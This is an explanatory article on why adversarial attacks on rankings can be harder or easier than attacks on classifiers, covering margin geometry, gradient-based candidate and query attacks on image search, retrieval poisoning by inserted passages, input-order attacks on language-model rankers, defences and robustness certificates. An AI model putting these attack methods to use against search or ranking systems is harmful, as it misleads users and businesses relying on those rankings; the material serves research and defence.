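# Why attacking a ranking of competing items can be harder than attacking a classifier

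## How classifiers and rankers turn scores into decisions

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate edit to the input of a machine-learning model that makes the model produce the output the attacker wants. The best-known attacks target image classifiers, which attach one label to each picture. An attacker alters the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and the label changes from cat to dog. A ranker instead puts a set of items in order, such as the products in a shop's image search, the documents for a search engine or the possible reviewers for a paper. Attackers have a motive to change these orders. For example, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* that a product's place in the results affects how often shoppers click on it, and so how well it sells.

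Several researchers consider rankings harder to attack than classifiers. Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023), in *QuadAttacK*, call it "extremely challenging" to make a classifier's top labels match a chosen list in a chosen order. Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020) had earlier argued in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* that existing attacks on classifiers are incompatible with ranking, although they took their optimiser from the work on classifiers. But whether a ranking is harder to attack depends on the attacker's goal. Moving one item up a single place can take a smaller edit than changing a class, because the item has to overtake only one neighbour.

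### Scores, labels and lists

Classifiers and rankers both start from scores. A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest one. Most networks also pass the logits through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1 and that people read as probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the logits are enough to determine the predicted class.

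A ranker scores every item it has to place, called a candidate, and sorts the candidates from highest to lowest score. In the image-search systems that Zhou and colleagues attacked in 2020, a neural network maps the query (the photograph that a shopper submits) and every product picture to points in one shared space, and the product nearest to the query comes first. The score is the negative of the distance. Most users look only at the top-k, the first k places, which can be treated as a set or as an ordered list. A product that slips from first to third is still in the top-three set, but it has dropped two places in the ordered list.

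The margin between two candidates is the difference between their scores. Adding the same amount to every score leaves all the margins unchanged, so the decision stays the same. A decision changes only when at least one margin changes sign.

Suppose the input is x = (1, 0.5), two numbers in place of the many thousands of pixel values in a photograph, and the candidates are A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0, 1). Each candidate's score is its dot product with x, found by multiplying the first numbers together, doing the same with the second numbers, and adding the results. A scores 1.0, B scores 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 and C scores 0.5. If the candidates are classes, a classifier returns only B, but if they are products, a ranker returns the full order B, A, C. The margin is 0.1 between B and A and 0.5 between A and C.

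Classifiers and rankers both compare scores, but a ranker's output depends on more of the comparisons. In the example above, B wins only because A and C score lower, and the order of A and C doesn't matter. A classifier with three classes therefore has three possible answers, whereas three candidates can be ordered in six ways and ten candidates in 3,628,800. Zhou and colleagues say that a classifier predicts each image independently, while a candidate's rank depends on the query and the other candidates. One photograph's label indeed has no effect on the next one's, but a classifier still compares the scores of the classes within each image.

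The example uses a pointwise ranker, in which each score depends only on x and the candidate being scored. A listwise ranker processes all the candidates together. Developers increasingly use large language models as listwise rankers to reorder search results or recommendations, and a candidate's place can then depend on factors unrelated to the candidate or the query. *Ranked by Position* (2026) studies an attacker who changes only the order in which the items enter the model, trying several orders and keeping the one that gives the target its best rank.

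### Edits, budgets and access

Researchers call the edit a perturbation and the largest edit they allow the budget. For images, the budget is usually a cap, written ε, on the change to any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.01 means that no value changes by more than a hundredth of the full range. Another common budget caps the Euclidean length of the edit, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This budget suits the A, B, C example better.

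How far an attack can move a candidate depends heavily on the budget, ε. In one 2020 experiment, Zhou and colleagues took images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and edited single candidates to raise them in the results for a single search image. (A query attack instead edits the search image, which is used to score every candidate.) The candidates began, on average, halfway down the list. With ε = 0.01 they rose only to 44.6 per cent of the way down, with ε = 0.1 to 12.7 per cent, and with ε = 0.3 to 2.1 per cent. That last budget is large, since it lets each pixel change by nearly a third of its range.

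The difficulty of an attack also depends on what the attacker can see. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) separates white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the model, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about the model beyond the outputs it returns for their inputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows a network's architecture but not its parameters. White-box access is a strong assumption for a live system, and researchers make it mainly to find out how bad the worst case is. NIST also divides black-box attacks on classifiers into score-based attacks, in which the attacker gets the model's confidence scores, and decision-based attacks, in which the attacker gets only the final label. A shopper looking at a page of results is closer to the decision-based case, because they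 see the order of the items but no scores, and usually only the top of that order. Research on text rankers began with white-box attacks and has since moved towards black-box ones, according to the review of earlier work in *RobustMask* (2025).

With white-box access, the standard tool is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used as their main attack on classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker defines a loss, a number that falls as the output gets closer to the goal. The gradient of the loss gives, for every number in the input, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. In each round, the attacker moves every input number a small fixed amount α in the opposite direction, then projects by returning any number outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. In symbols, x(t+1) = Π[x(t) −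 α · sign(∇L(x(t)))], where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and Π the projection. (Mądry and colleagues write a plus sign because their attacker raises the classifier's own training loss.) They restarted the procedure from as many as 100,000 random points around a single image and found that the final losses were close together, so they conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not find much better edits. That evidence is about classifiers. The same two steps work on a ranking, but with an extra difficulty. A rank is a whole number that stays the same while the scores change slightly and then jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and the attacker has to build the loss from the scores instead.

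### Goals as inequalities

An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds if any wrong class scores higher than the true one. The attacker has to satisfy only one inequality and can choose whichever wrong class is easiest to raise. A targeted attack specifies the class that must score highest, so with n classes the target's score must exceed n − 1 others. *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* (Zhang and Wu, 2019) formulates the targeted attack as a constrained problem of finding the smallest perturbation that gives the target the highest score and keeps the edited image valid.

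To put k candidates into a full order, the attacker needs the first to score above the second, the second above the third, and so on. These k − 1 inequalities between neighbours also settle every other pair, because if the first beats the second and the second beats the third, the first must beat the third. The total number of pairs is k(k − 1)/2, which is 3 for three candidates, 45 for ten and 300 for twenty-five.

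A targeted attack on ten classes and a full order of ten candidates must each satisfy nine inequalities, so the number of inequalities alone does not show that rankings are harder to attack. In the targeted attack, the same class must win all nine comparisons, and raising its score relative to the rest helps with every one. In a full order, each candidate between the first and the last must score below one neighbour and above the other, so its score can be too high or too low. Any edit that produces a full order with C on top also achieves the targeted attack with C as the winner, so the smallest edit for the full order is at least as large as the smallest edit for the targeted attack.

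Zhang and Wu found that an attack can fool a classifier while leaving the true class near the top of its ranking. They tested the Carlini–Wagner attack, a widely used targeted method that looks for very small edits, on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. With the longer of two search settings, the attack succeeded every time, but the true class stayed in the top five in 87 per cent of cases, and its average rank was 2.6. Partly for this reason, they proposed attacks that dictate the first several labels in order.

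We can find the smallest edits for the three candidates in the example by hand. The shortest edit that closes a margin moves x along the difference between the two candidates, and its length is the margin divided by the length of that difference. For C and A, the margin is 0.5 and the difference C − A is (−1, 1), which has length 1.41, so the edit has length 0.35. At that length the two scores tie, and a slightly longer edit puts C ahead.

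| Goal, starting from B, A, C | What must hold | Length of smallest edit |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted: B loses first place | A above B, or C above B | 0.16 |
| Targeted: C wins | C above A and C above B | 0.67 |
| C rises one place | C above A | 0.35 |
| Full order A, B, C | A above B and B above C | 0.16 |

Raising C by one place takes about half the edit needed to make C the winning class. Forcing the full order A, B, C takes no larger an edit than the untargeted attack, because C is already last and stays there. This three-candidate example shows that ranking goals don't always require larger edits than classification goals, but it proves nothing else about real systems. Neighbours also matter when attackers feed false reports into a ranking built from users' data. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (2025) finds that raising the usable rival right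 next to an item pushes that item down more effectively than raising one further away.

A full order can also be partly right. Researchers usually measure how closely it matches the desired order with Kendall's tau, which Kendall (1938) proposed in *A new measure of rank correlation* for comparing two rankings of the same objects. Tau is the number of pairs of candidates in the desired order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for a perfect match, −1 for a complete reversal, and 0 on average for random orders. If the attacker wants A, B, C and the ranker returns B, A, C, two pairs are right and one is wrong, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

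In their relative-order paper, Zhou and colleagues study the order of a few chosen candidates among themselves, wherever they stand in the full list. They prefer tau to a success rate because an edit that satisfies every inequality may not exist. Tau's weakness is that it gives every pair the same weight. If the desired order is B, A, C, the results A, B, C and B, C, A both get 0.33, although a seller would care that only A, B, C takes first place away from B.

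### Four meanings of "harder"

*Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compares models by combining the results of many attacks into one "empirical robustness score". The score is useful for choosing between two defences. It is less useful for deciding whether rankings are harder to attack than classifiers, because "harder" can mean at least four things, and a ranking may be harder to attack in one sense but not in another.

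The table above uses the size of the smallest successful edit, which is the natural measure for a white-box attacker. For a large network, this size is usually infeasible to compute exactly. A successful attack gives only an upper bound, because a smaller edit may also work.

Some orders are impossible for a given set of candidates, and even a better optimiser cannot produce them. Proving that a change is impossible requires a certificate, which shows that no edit within the budget can produce it. A failed search is not enough. For classifiers, NIST describes randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the input, takes the most likely prediction and yields guarantees of this kind. *RobustMask* seeks comparable guarantees for text rankers by masking text at random.

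The difficulty of a black-box attack also depends on the number of queries, which here means the trial inputs that the attacker sends to the model. NIST calls reducing this number the main challenge in black-box attacks, and says that recent methods typically evade classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries. A shop may not tolerate even that many in a short time because, as Zhou and colleagues note, a burst of repeated searches can look like an attempt to overload the service. Finding the edit that produces a particular order might take far too many queries, even if the edit itself is tiny.

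Finally, an attack on a ranking may stop working when the competing items change. A classifier's classes normally stay fixed until someone retrains it, while a shop's stock changes all the time. Suppose an attacker edits x to (1.06, 0.32). A now scores 1.06 and B 1.04, so A leads. The shop then adds a product D = (0.9, 0.5), which scores 1.11, and A falls back to second place even though the edit hasn't changed. A stays above B because a pointwise ranker scores each of them independently of D. With a listwise ranker, adding D could reverse the order of A and B too.

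## How one edit moves the scores of several candidates

When an attacker edits a search photograph, every product's score changes, because the ranker compares every product with that photograph. The order changes only if some scores move more than others. For linear scores, like those in the A, B, C example, a short calculation gives the smallest edit that can swap two candidates.

### The margin formula

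Each candidate i has a vector w_i, and its score is w_i · x. An attacker who adds an edit d to x changes this score by w_i · d and the score of a rival j by w_j · d, so the margin between the two changes by (w_i − w_j) · d.

Now suppose that j leads i by a margin m. To draw level, the attacker needs (w_i − w_j) · d = m. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, and it reaches that limit only when both vectors point the same way. The edit must therefore have a length of at least

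m / ‖w_i − w_j‖

where the double bars stand for Euclidean length. The shortest edit points along w_i − w_j.

In the example, B leads A by 0.1. Moving x along A's vector, (1, 0), raises A's score fastest, but B's vector points in much the same direction, so B gains 0.8 for every 1.0 that A gains. The gap closes by only 0.2 per unit of length, and the scores are equal after a move of 0.5. Moving x along the difference A − B, which is (0.2, −0.6) and has length 0.632, closes the gap after 0.1/0.632 = 0.158, less than a third of the distance.

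| Edit to x | Length when A and B tie | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Along A | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Along A − B | 0.158 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.35 |

The shorter edit barely raises A's score. It works mostly by moving in a direction that lowers B while raising A. It also lowers C by 0.15, which widens C's gap behind B from 0.6 to 0.7. An attacker who wanted both A and C to outrank B would be closer to that goal for A but further from it for C.

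The formula also applies to the scores of a linear classifier. *Margin-Based Regularization and Selective Sampling in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a way to train networks so that each input lies further from the boundary between its true class and the closest competing class. An attacker who wants a particular order may have to cross several such boundaries, and an edit that moves the input toward one can move it away from another.

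With a cap ε on each pixel, the attacker can change every input number by the full ε in whichever direction helps. The margin closes when ε reaches m divided by the sum of the absolute differences between the two vectors. For A and B that is 0.1/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.125. This sum usually grows with the number of inputs, so tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the margin. Zhou and colleagues (2021) found that attacks worked better on a network that takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 numbers) than on one that takes grey images of 28 by 28 (784 numbers). They thought the size of the input was part of the reason.

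### When similar rivals are hard to separate

The margin alone is a poor predictor of how large an edit an attack needs. Suppose B's place goes to a rival F = (1.05, 0.1), which also scores 1.1, so the margin is still 0.1. F is much more similar to A than B was, so most edits that raise A's score raise F's almost as much. The difference between F and A has a length of only 0.112, so the smallest edit that closes the gap has length 0.89. That is more than five times the length needed against B, and more than the 0.67 needed for C to win from last place in the original list.

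Similar rivals don't always require such a long edit, though. If w · x is the whole score, the margin also shrinks as the rival becomes more similar. Moving F halfway towards A halves both the margin and the length of the difference between their vectors, so the edit still has length 0.89. The edit's length here depends on the angle between x and that difference. It is long when x points roughly along the difference, as it does for F and A, and short when x is nearly at right angles to it, as it is for B and A.

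Similarity becomes a much bigger obstacle when part of the score doesn't depend on x. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) analyses linear classifiers with scores of the form w · x + b, where b is a fixed number for each class. In a shop, b could be a bonus for popular products. The bonus widens the margin without changing the difference between the vectors. If two photographs of the same shoe have vectors only 0.01 apart, and a bonus puts one photograph's score 0.1 ahead, the attacker needs an edit of length 10 to swap their ranks, about nine times the length of x.

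### From linear scores to neural networks

A neural network's scores are almost linear in the pixels for a small enough edit, though not in general. The gradient g_i of candidate i's score replaces w_i, and the score after the edit is approximately the old score plus g_i · d. The estimated length of the smallest edit is then m / ‖g_i − g_j‖. This estimate holds only near x because the gradients change as the input moves, so projected gradient descent takes small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one.

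In image search, the products' scores are linked even more closely. An edit to the query can move only the query's point in the shared space, and the products' stored points stay fixed. In the 2021 experiments, every point lay at distance 1 from the origin, so sorting products by their distance from the query gives the same order as sorting by the dot product of the query's point and each product's point. Any difference between two products' gradients then comes from the difference between their stored points. Products that lie close together in the space therefore gain or lose nearly the same amount from any small edit to the query.

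### Editing the candidate instead

In 2020, Zhou and colleagues defined two attacks, according to whether the attacker can change a candidate or the query. In a Candidate Attack, a seller edits the picture of their own product to raise its rank, or a rival's picture to lower the rival's. In a Query Attack, someone such as a malicious advertising company intercepts the photograph a shopper is searching with and edits it to raise or lower a chosen set of products.

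Under a pointwise ranker, a Candidate Attack leaves the other candidates' scores fixed. If the attacker can change A's vector in the example, moving it from (1, 0) to (1.08, 0.04) raises A's score to 1.1, level with B. This edit has length 0.089, which is the margin divided by the length of x. Because B's score stays fixed, the similarity between A and B doesn't matter. To take first place, A only has to pass the highest score on the list. For a single query, this is simpler than forcing a classifier to choose a particular class, because the edit that raises the target class's score also changes the scores of the other classes.

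A seller who wants a product to rank well for many queries faces a similar difficulty. Take two queries, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a candidate whose vector has length 1. If the vector points halfway between the queries, the candidate scores 0.71 for both. If each query already has a rival that scores 0.9, the candidate doesn't come first for either, and turning its vector towards one query lowers its score for the other. Zhou and colleagues reported in 2021 that their attack weakens as they add queries. They attributed this partly to geometry, because a candidate can't be close to two queries that are far apart, and suspected that their optimiser, which uses only gradients, also contributed.

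### The 2020 experiments and what came after

Zhou and colleagues used projected gradient descent for both attacks. To raise candidate c, a Candidate Attack minimizes the sum of [d(q, c) − d(q, x)]₊ over all chosen queries q and all rivals x, where d is the distance in the shared space and the subscript plus means that negative values count as zero. Each term measures how far c lags behind one rival for one query, and is zero once c is ahead. A Query Attack sums the same terms over the chosen candidates instead of the chosen queries. Reversing the signs gives the attacks that lower a rank. None of these attacks sets the order of the chosen candidates among themselves, which was the aim of the later work on relative order.

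A Query Attack can also disturb the other results. An edited photograph of a lamp may start to return shelves and toasters, which would alert the shopper. The researchers therefore added a second term to the loss to help keep the five best original results near the top. They tested one, two, five and ten queries or candidates on the MNIST digits, small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and Stanford Online Products, a collection of 120,000 eBay photographs. They chose these queries or candidates at random for attacks meant to raise a candidate's rank, but from the top 1 per cent for attacks meant to lower it, because an attacker has little reason to demote a product that nobody sees.

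The table shows the average rank after the attack, as a percentage of the way down the list. Each column is for a different number of queries in a Candidate Attack or candidates in a Query Attack.

| Attack | Start | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ε = 0.3: Candidate Attack, raise | 50 | 2.1 | 9.1 | 13.0 | 17.9 |
| Digits, ε = 0.3: Query Attack, raise, other results unprotected | 50 | 0.2 | 6.3 | 18.5 | 29.6 |
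| Digits, ε = 0.3: Query Attack, raise, top five protected | 50 | 6.3 | 11.2 | 22.5 | 32.1 |
| Digits, ε = 0.3: Candidate Attack, lower | 2.1 | 93.9 | 93.2 | 93.0 | 92.9 |
| Digits, ε = 0.3: Query Attack, lower, other results unprotected | 0.5 | 94.1 | 93.2 | 92.6 | 92.3 |
| Products, ε = 0.01: Candidate Attack, raise | 50 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Products, ε = 0.01: Query Attack, raise, top five protected | 50 | 4.8 | 7.0 | 16.3 | 25.8 |

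Raising one candidate for one query is easy. On the product photographs, a change of 1 per cent per pixel moved an average product almost to the top of the ranking. Raising ten random candidates with one edited query is much harder, even when the attacker doesn't care about the other results. An edit that brings the query closer to one random product often moves it further from another, and only one of the ten can rank first.

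The lowering attacks remain almost as effective as the number of queries grows, but this doesn't prove that lowering is easier in itself. The queries in the lowering tests all came from the candidate's own neighbourhood, and Zhou and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that such queries resemble one another, so a single move away from the group lowers the candidate's rank for all of them. The raising tests used unrelated queries, so the two sets of tests differ in both the direction of the attack and the similarity of the queries.

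Percentages can also make an attack look stronger than it would seem to a shopper. On Fashion-MNIST, the strongest Candidate Attack raised its target to 1.3 per cent for a single query, which is still only about 130th place among the 10,000 test pictures. All these results assume white-box access. An edit made on the small digit network raised the candidate to 2.1 per cent on that network, but only to 31.3 per cent on a larger one, ResNet-18.

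Some of the weak results came from the search rather than the geometry. In 2021, on photographs of cars, the Query Attack that protects the top five moved a single candidate 10.0 per cent of the way down the ranking with a cap of 2/255, but only 3.8 per cent with a cap of 8/255. Any edit that fits the smaller cap also fits the larger one, so a perfect search would do at least as well with the larger cap. Zhou and colleagues explain that larger edits disturb the original results more, and the optimisation then goes towards restoring them.

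In *Adversarial Video Promotion Against Text-to-Video Retrieval*, Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried a harder version of the many-query problem, editing a video so that it would come first for a group of related text queries. They picture each query as the centre of a sphere that reaches as far as its current best result. To come first for every query, the video has to enter the region where all the spheres overlap. They built each edit with ten queries and tested it on ten others from the same group. On one standard collection and model, with the edit capped at 16/255, the share of test queries for which the video came first rose from 4.9 to 47.8 per cent.

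With the cap removed, that share still reached only 66.9 per cent, and it ranged from 67 to 94 per cent across all the models and collections. Tian and colleagues conclude that the positions of the videos and queries in the shared space limit the attack. That is plausible, but some of the shortfall may have other causes, because the test queries were not the ones used to build the edit and the search stopped after 128 steps. Increasing the number of queries from 10 to 500 made the attack over 40 per cent weaker on one model, but on two others the results improved and then levelled off.

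Related queries can help an attacker who wants to be seen often but doesn't need first place every time. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) studies text search, where the attacker inserts a new passage whose vector lies close to the average vector of queries about some concept. One passage reached the top ten for more than 65 per cent of unseen queries about the concept. An attacker who can insert several passages divides the queries into groups and writes one passage for each group, so no single passage has to rank well for all the queries.

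### Defending the ranker

The margin formula suggests that developers can make a ranker more robust by widening the margins or by reducing how far an edit moves the scores apart. The first defence by Zhou and colleagues, in 2020, did the latter. They had tried to adapt Mądry and colleagues' method for classifiers, which trains the network on attacked images, but the training broke down, possibly because the images were too difficult. They then trained on images edited to land as far as possible from their original positions in the shared space. Every ranking attack has to move a point, so a network that keeps its points still should resist all of them.

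On the digits, the strongest Candidate Attack for one query raised its target to 2.1 per cent of the way down the ranking without the defence, but only to 30.7 per cent with it. Recall@1, the share of ordinary searches whose first result belongs to the right class, fell only from 99.1 to 98.3 per cent. On the product photographs, Recall@1 fell from 63.1 to 46.4 per cent, and the protection was weak, since the attack with ε = 0.06 still raised its target to 0.1 per cent.

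By 2021 Zhou and colleagues had found that this method pushes training images in arbitrary directions, so some land among images of another class and mislead the training. Their replacement, the Anti-Collapse Triplet, takes a query, a candidate that matches it and one that doesn't. It edits the two candidates so that their points move closer together, then trains the network to separate them. On the products, with a cap of 8/255, a Candidate Attack for one query reached 0.1 per cent without a defence, 12.5 per cent with the old defence and 24.1 per cent with the new one. Recall@1 with the new defence was 47.5 per cent, still 15 points below the undefended network.

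The top of the list remained easy to disturb. In one test, the attacker edited the query to push the original first result out of the top four. Even with the new defence, that result stayed in the top four in only 15.3 per cent of attacks on the product collection and in fewer than 2 per cent on each of the other four.

These networks were small by current standards, and later defences changed the training more than they changed the loss of accuracy. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) reviews this work, including a method that makes training more efficient by controlling how difficult the attacked examples are. It reports a typical loss of about 15 to 26 points of Recall@1 on photographs of birds and products, roughly the same as with the Anti-Collapse Triplet in 2021. Starting from a large pretrained model may help. *Adversarially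 Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tests a robust version of CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text. In a search through 15,000 photographs, the robust version still found images with the right content after an attack on the query, while two competing models did not. The comparison used selected examples, so it gives no success rate.

A defence that survives one attack may still fail against a better one. Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, therefore built an image-search model with a certificate of robustness. They smooth the model to limit how much its retrieval score can change when the query changes. They can then calculate, for each query, a Euclidean radius within which no edit affects Recall@1. The certificate covers only the first result, so an edit within that radius could still reorder the rest of the list.

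## Orders that no edit can reach

Some orders cannot be reached by an edit of any size, because no input produces them. Others can be produced, but only by inputs outside the edit budget. The candidates' positions are enough to determine whether any input produces a given order. With a neural network, it is harder to prove that an order lies outside the budget, because the proof has to limit how far any allowed edit can move the scores.

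### Three candidates, four orders

Suppose three products lie on a line in the shared space, and the ranker sorts them by distance from the query. No query can rank the middle product last, because it would have to be closer to both outer products than to the middle one. Queries closer to the first product than to the middle one lie beyond a boundary halfway between those two. Queries closer to the third product than to the middle one lie beyond another boundary, on the opposite side of the middle product. These two regions never overlap, however many dimensions the space has, so only four of the six orders are possible.

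The A, B, C example has a similar gap. Since B = 0.8A + 0.6C, B's score is always 0.8 times A's plus 0.6 times C's. If x can't contain negative numbers, as with pixel values, B outscores the lower of A and C unless x is all zeros, in which case everything ties. A and C therefore can't be the top two. The order depends only on how x₁ and x₂, the two numbers in x, compare.

| Order | Inputs that produce it |
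|---|---|
| A, B, C | x₁ is more than 3 times x₂ |
| B, A, C | x₁ is between 1 and 3 times x₂ |
| B, C, A | x₂ is between 1 and 2 times x₁ |
| C, B, A | x₂ is more than 2 times x₁ |

An attacker who puts C first must also put A last. Systems that match papers to reviewers by topic can have the same restriction, because a paper's share of a topic can't be negative.

If x can contain negative numbers, the missing orders become possible. For example, the input (−1, −1.1) gives A a score of −1, C a score of −1.1 and B a score of −1.46.

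### Counting the reachable orders

In 1967 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted the orders that dot-product scores can produce, known as linearly inducible orderings. When x consists of two numbers, n candidates in general position allow n(n − 1) orders. (General position excludes coincidences, such as two pairs of candidates that tie for exactly the same inputs.) Each pair of candidates ties along one line through the origin, so there are n(n − 1)/2 lines, which cut the plane into n(n − 1) sectors. The order stays the same within a sector, and crossing a line swaps one pair.

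Three candidates therefore allow all six orders. Non-negative inputs cover only a quarter of the plane, however, and in the A, B, C example they reach only four of the six sectors. Four candidates allow 12 of 24 orders, and ten allow 90 of 3,628,800, or one in 40,320. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) point out in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* that changing the candidates' vectors changes which orders are possible but not how many.

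Sorting by distance can produce more orders. It is equivalent to sorting by the dot product minus a fixed number for each candidate (half the squared length of its vector), which works like the popularity bonus described earlier. The lines where pairs tie no longer all pass through the origin, so they cut the plane into more pieces. Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues (2021), in *Permutations of point sets in $\mathbb{R}^d$*, describe the problem as an election in which each voter ranks the politicians from nearest to furthest on the issues. They build on a 1977 theorem by Good and Tideman, which gives the largest possible number of orders for any number of candidates and dimensions. For four candidates in the plane it is 18. For ten candidates, the theorem gives these values:

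| Dimensions | Most orders possible | Share of all orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 916 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 10,366 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 342,964 | 9.5% |
| 7 | 2,239,344 | 62% |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 100% |

These counts are maximums. Carbonero and colleagues prove that the minimum number of orders for n items is 2n − 2 in any number of dimensions, and that equally spaced points on a line reach it. Ten products that differ in only one respect, by equal steps, allow just 18 orders, even in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

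A model needs n − 1 dimensions to be able to produce every order of n candidates. Most classifiers with many classes have far fewer. A translation model may choose among 30,000 words and word fragments, called tokens, using 1,024-dimensional vectors, so it cannot produce most full orders of its tokens.

A classifier can also have individual classes that never win. If a class's vector is a weighted average of other classes' vectors, its score is the same average of their scores, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Grivas and colleagues looked for such classes in 7 language models and 143 translation models. For each token, they first ran a quick search for an input that made it win. If the search failed, they used linear programming, which either finds such an input or proves that none exists. Only 13 models, all of them for translation, had tokens that could never win, and these tokens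 were rare and mostly meaningless fragments. Rankings are harder to control than classifications in this respect, because nearly every token in these models can come first but most of the full orders can't occur.

### Which sets can come top

An attacker may only care which candidates reach the top k, not their order. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, ask how many dimensions a search system's vectors need before every set of k documents can be the top k for some query. They study systems that represent each query and document by a single vector, called an embedding, and score each document by the dot product of its vector with the query's. All the vectors have length 1.

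Their theorem requires a gap in the scores. Every document in the set must score at least 2γ more than every document outside it, for some fixed γ above zero. If n documents allow every set of k with this gap, the number of dimensions d must be at least

log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. The proof fits small balls into a large one. A short move of the query changes the scores only slightly, so two queries that produce different sets must lie at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore don't overlap. They all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, and a comparison of volumes shows that it has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them.

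Weller and colleagues take γ = 0.1 as roughly typical of current models. A collection of a million documents then needs at least 12 dimensions for every possible pair to be retrievable, 52 for every set of ten, 425 for every set of 100 and 3,296 for every set of 1,000. Web search engines mostly use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research models have about 4,096. At these sizes, the theorem rules out some large sets but barely restricts which ten results can appear on a first page.

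The result also depends on the gap. Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction*, study models that rank the possible answers to a query about a network of facts. They use a 1985 construction which implies that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for every set of k documents, however many documents there are, provided that the documents' vectors are suitably placed and any gap above zero counts. Under those conditions, 21 dimensions are enough for sets of ten, and 2,001 are enough for sets of 1,000, well below the 3,296 in the theorem with the gap. But the gaps may be tiny, and search engines often round their stored vectors to save space, which could erase the gaps and make some sets unavailable in practice.

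Weller and colleagues also ran a test without the language model, using gradient descent to adjust the query and document vectors directly. They added documents until it could no longer produce every pair. With 100 documents, it needed more than 18 dimensions to do so. They fitted a curve to results from low-dimensional spaces and extrapolated limits of about 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. These limits reflect the optimiser more than the geometry, because the 1985 construction produces every pair in five dimensions for any number of documents.

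LIMIT, a collection built to test real embedding models, has 50,000 short descriptions of what people like and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X", each with two correct answers. The answers all come from the same 46 descriptions and use nearly every possible pair of them. The models struggled to place even 20 per cent of the correct answers in the top 100. They also failed to solve a version with only those 46 descriptions. Training one model on similar questions raised the share of correct answers it placed in the top ten only from near zero to at most 2.8 per cent.

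This is strong evidence that the models handle unusual combinations badly, but a shortage of dimensions can't fully explain why. With freely placed vectors, 12 dimensions were enough to solve the 46-description version, and the tested models had at least 1,024 at full size. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the results on even this smaller version point to other weaknesses in the models. They also say that their theory can't predict which kinds of combination will fail, so an attacker can't use it to decide whether a particular set is worth pursuing. The theory also doesn't cover listwise rankers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model, was given all 46 descriptions together and answered all 1,000 questions correctly.

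### When every order exists

An attacker rarely wants to arrange a whole catalogue. If the k candidates the attacker chooses have linearly independent vectors, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, an unrestricted x can give them any scores. Each desired score s_i sets one equation, w_i · x = s_i, and k independent equations always have a solution. Ten different products in a 512-dimensional space will normally have independent vectors, so an unrestricted x can put them in any of their 3,628,800 relative orders.

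This argument is a serious objection to blaming geometry for the difficulty of attacking image search. For a handful of chosen products, the attacker's budget usually determines which orders are reachable. But the argument doesn't cover the rest of the catalogue. Other products may land above or between the chosen ones, so the attacker may get the right relative order without getting the right top ten. The argument also assumes that the attacker can put the query's point anywhere in the space. In practice they edit pixels, and the network may not map any valid photograph to the required point.

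In the A, B, C example, the order A, C, B exists when x may contain negative numbers, but the shortest edit from (1, 0.5) to its boundary has length 1.12. That is the length of x itself, so the attacker has to cancel the entire input. An attacker limited to shorter edits cannot reach the order, just as if no input produced it. When scores are linear, quadratic programming can find the shortest edit.

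For linear scores, the margin formula also guarantees that no edit shorter than 0.158, the length that brings A level with B, can change the original order B, A, C. An edit of length 0.3 could put A ahead of B, but it couldn't bring C into the top two, because moving C past either rival takes an edit of at least 0.35. In this case, the top-two set tolerates edits more than twice as long as the full order does.

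### Certificates from random noise

The margin formula no longer guarantees anything about a neural network once the edit is large enough to change the gradients. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by replacing the model with its average over noisy inputs. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019) extended the method from a classifier's top label to its top k labels.

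The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel, and runs the original classifier on each copy. The smoothed classifier returns the k labels that come up most often. An attacker's edit shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with σ, the distributions of noisy copies before and after the edit overlap heavily, so no label's share can change much, regardless of how the original classifier works.

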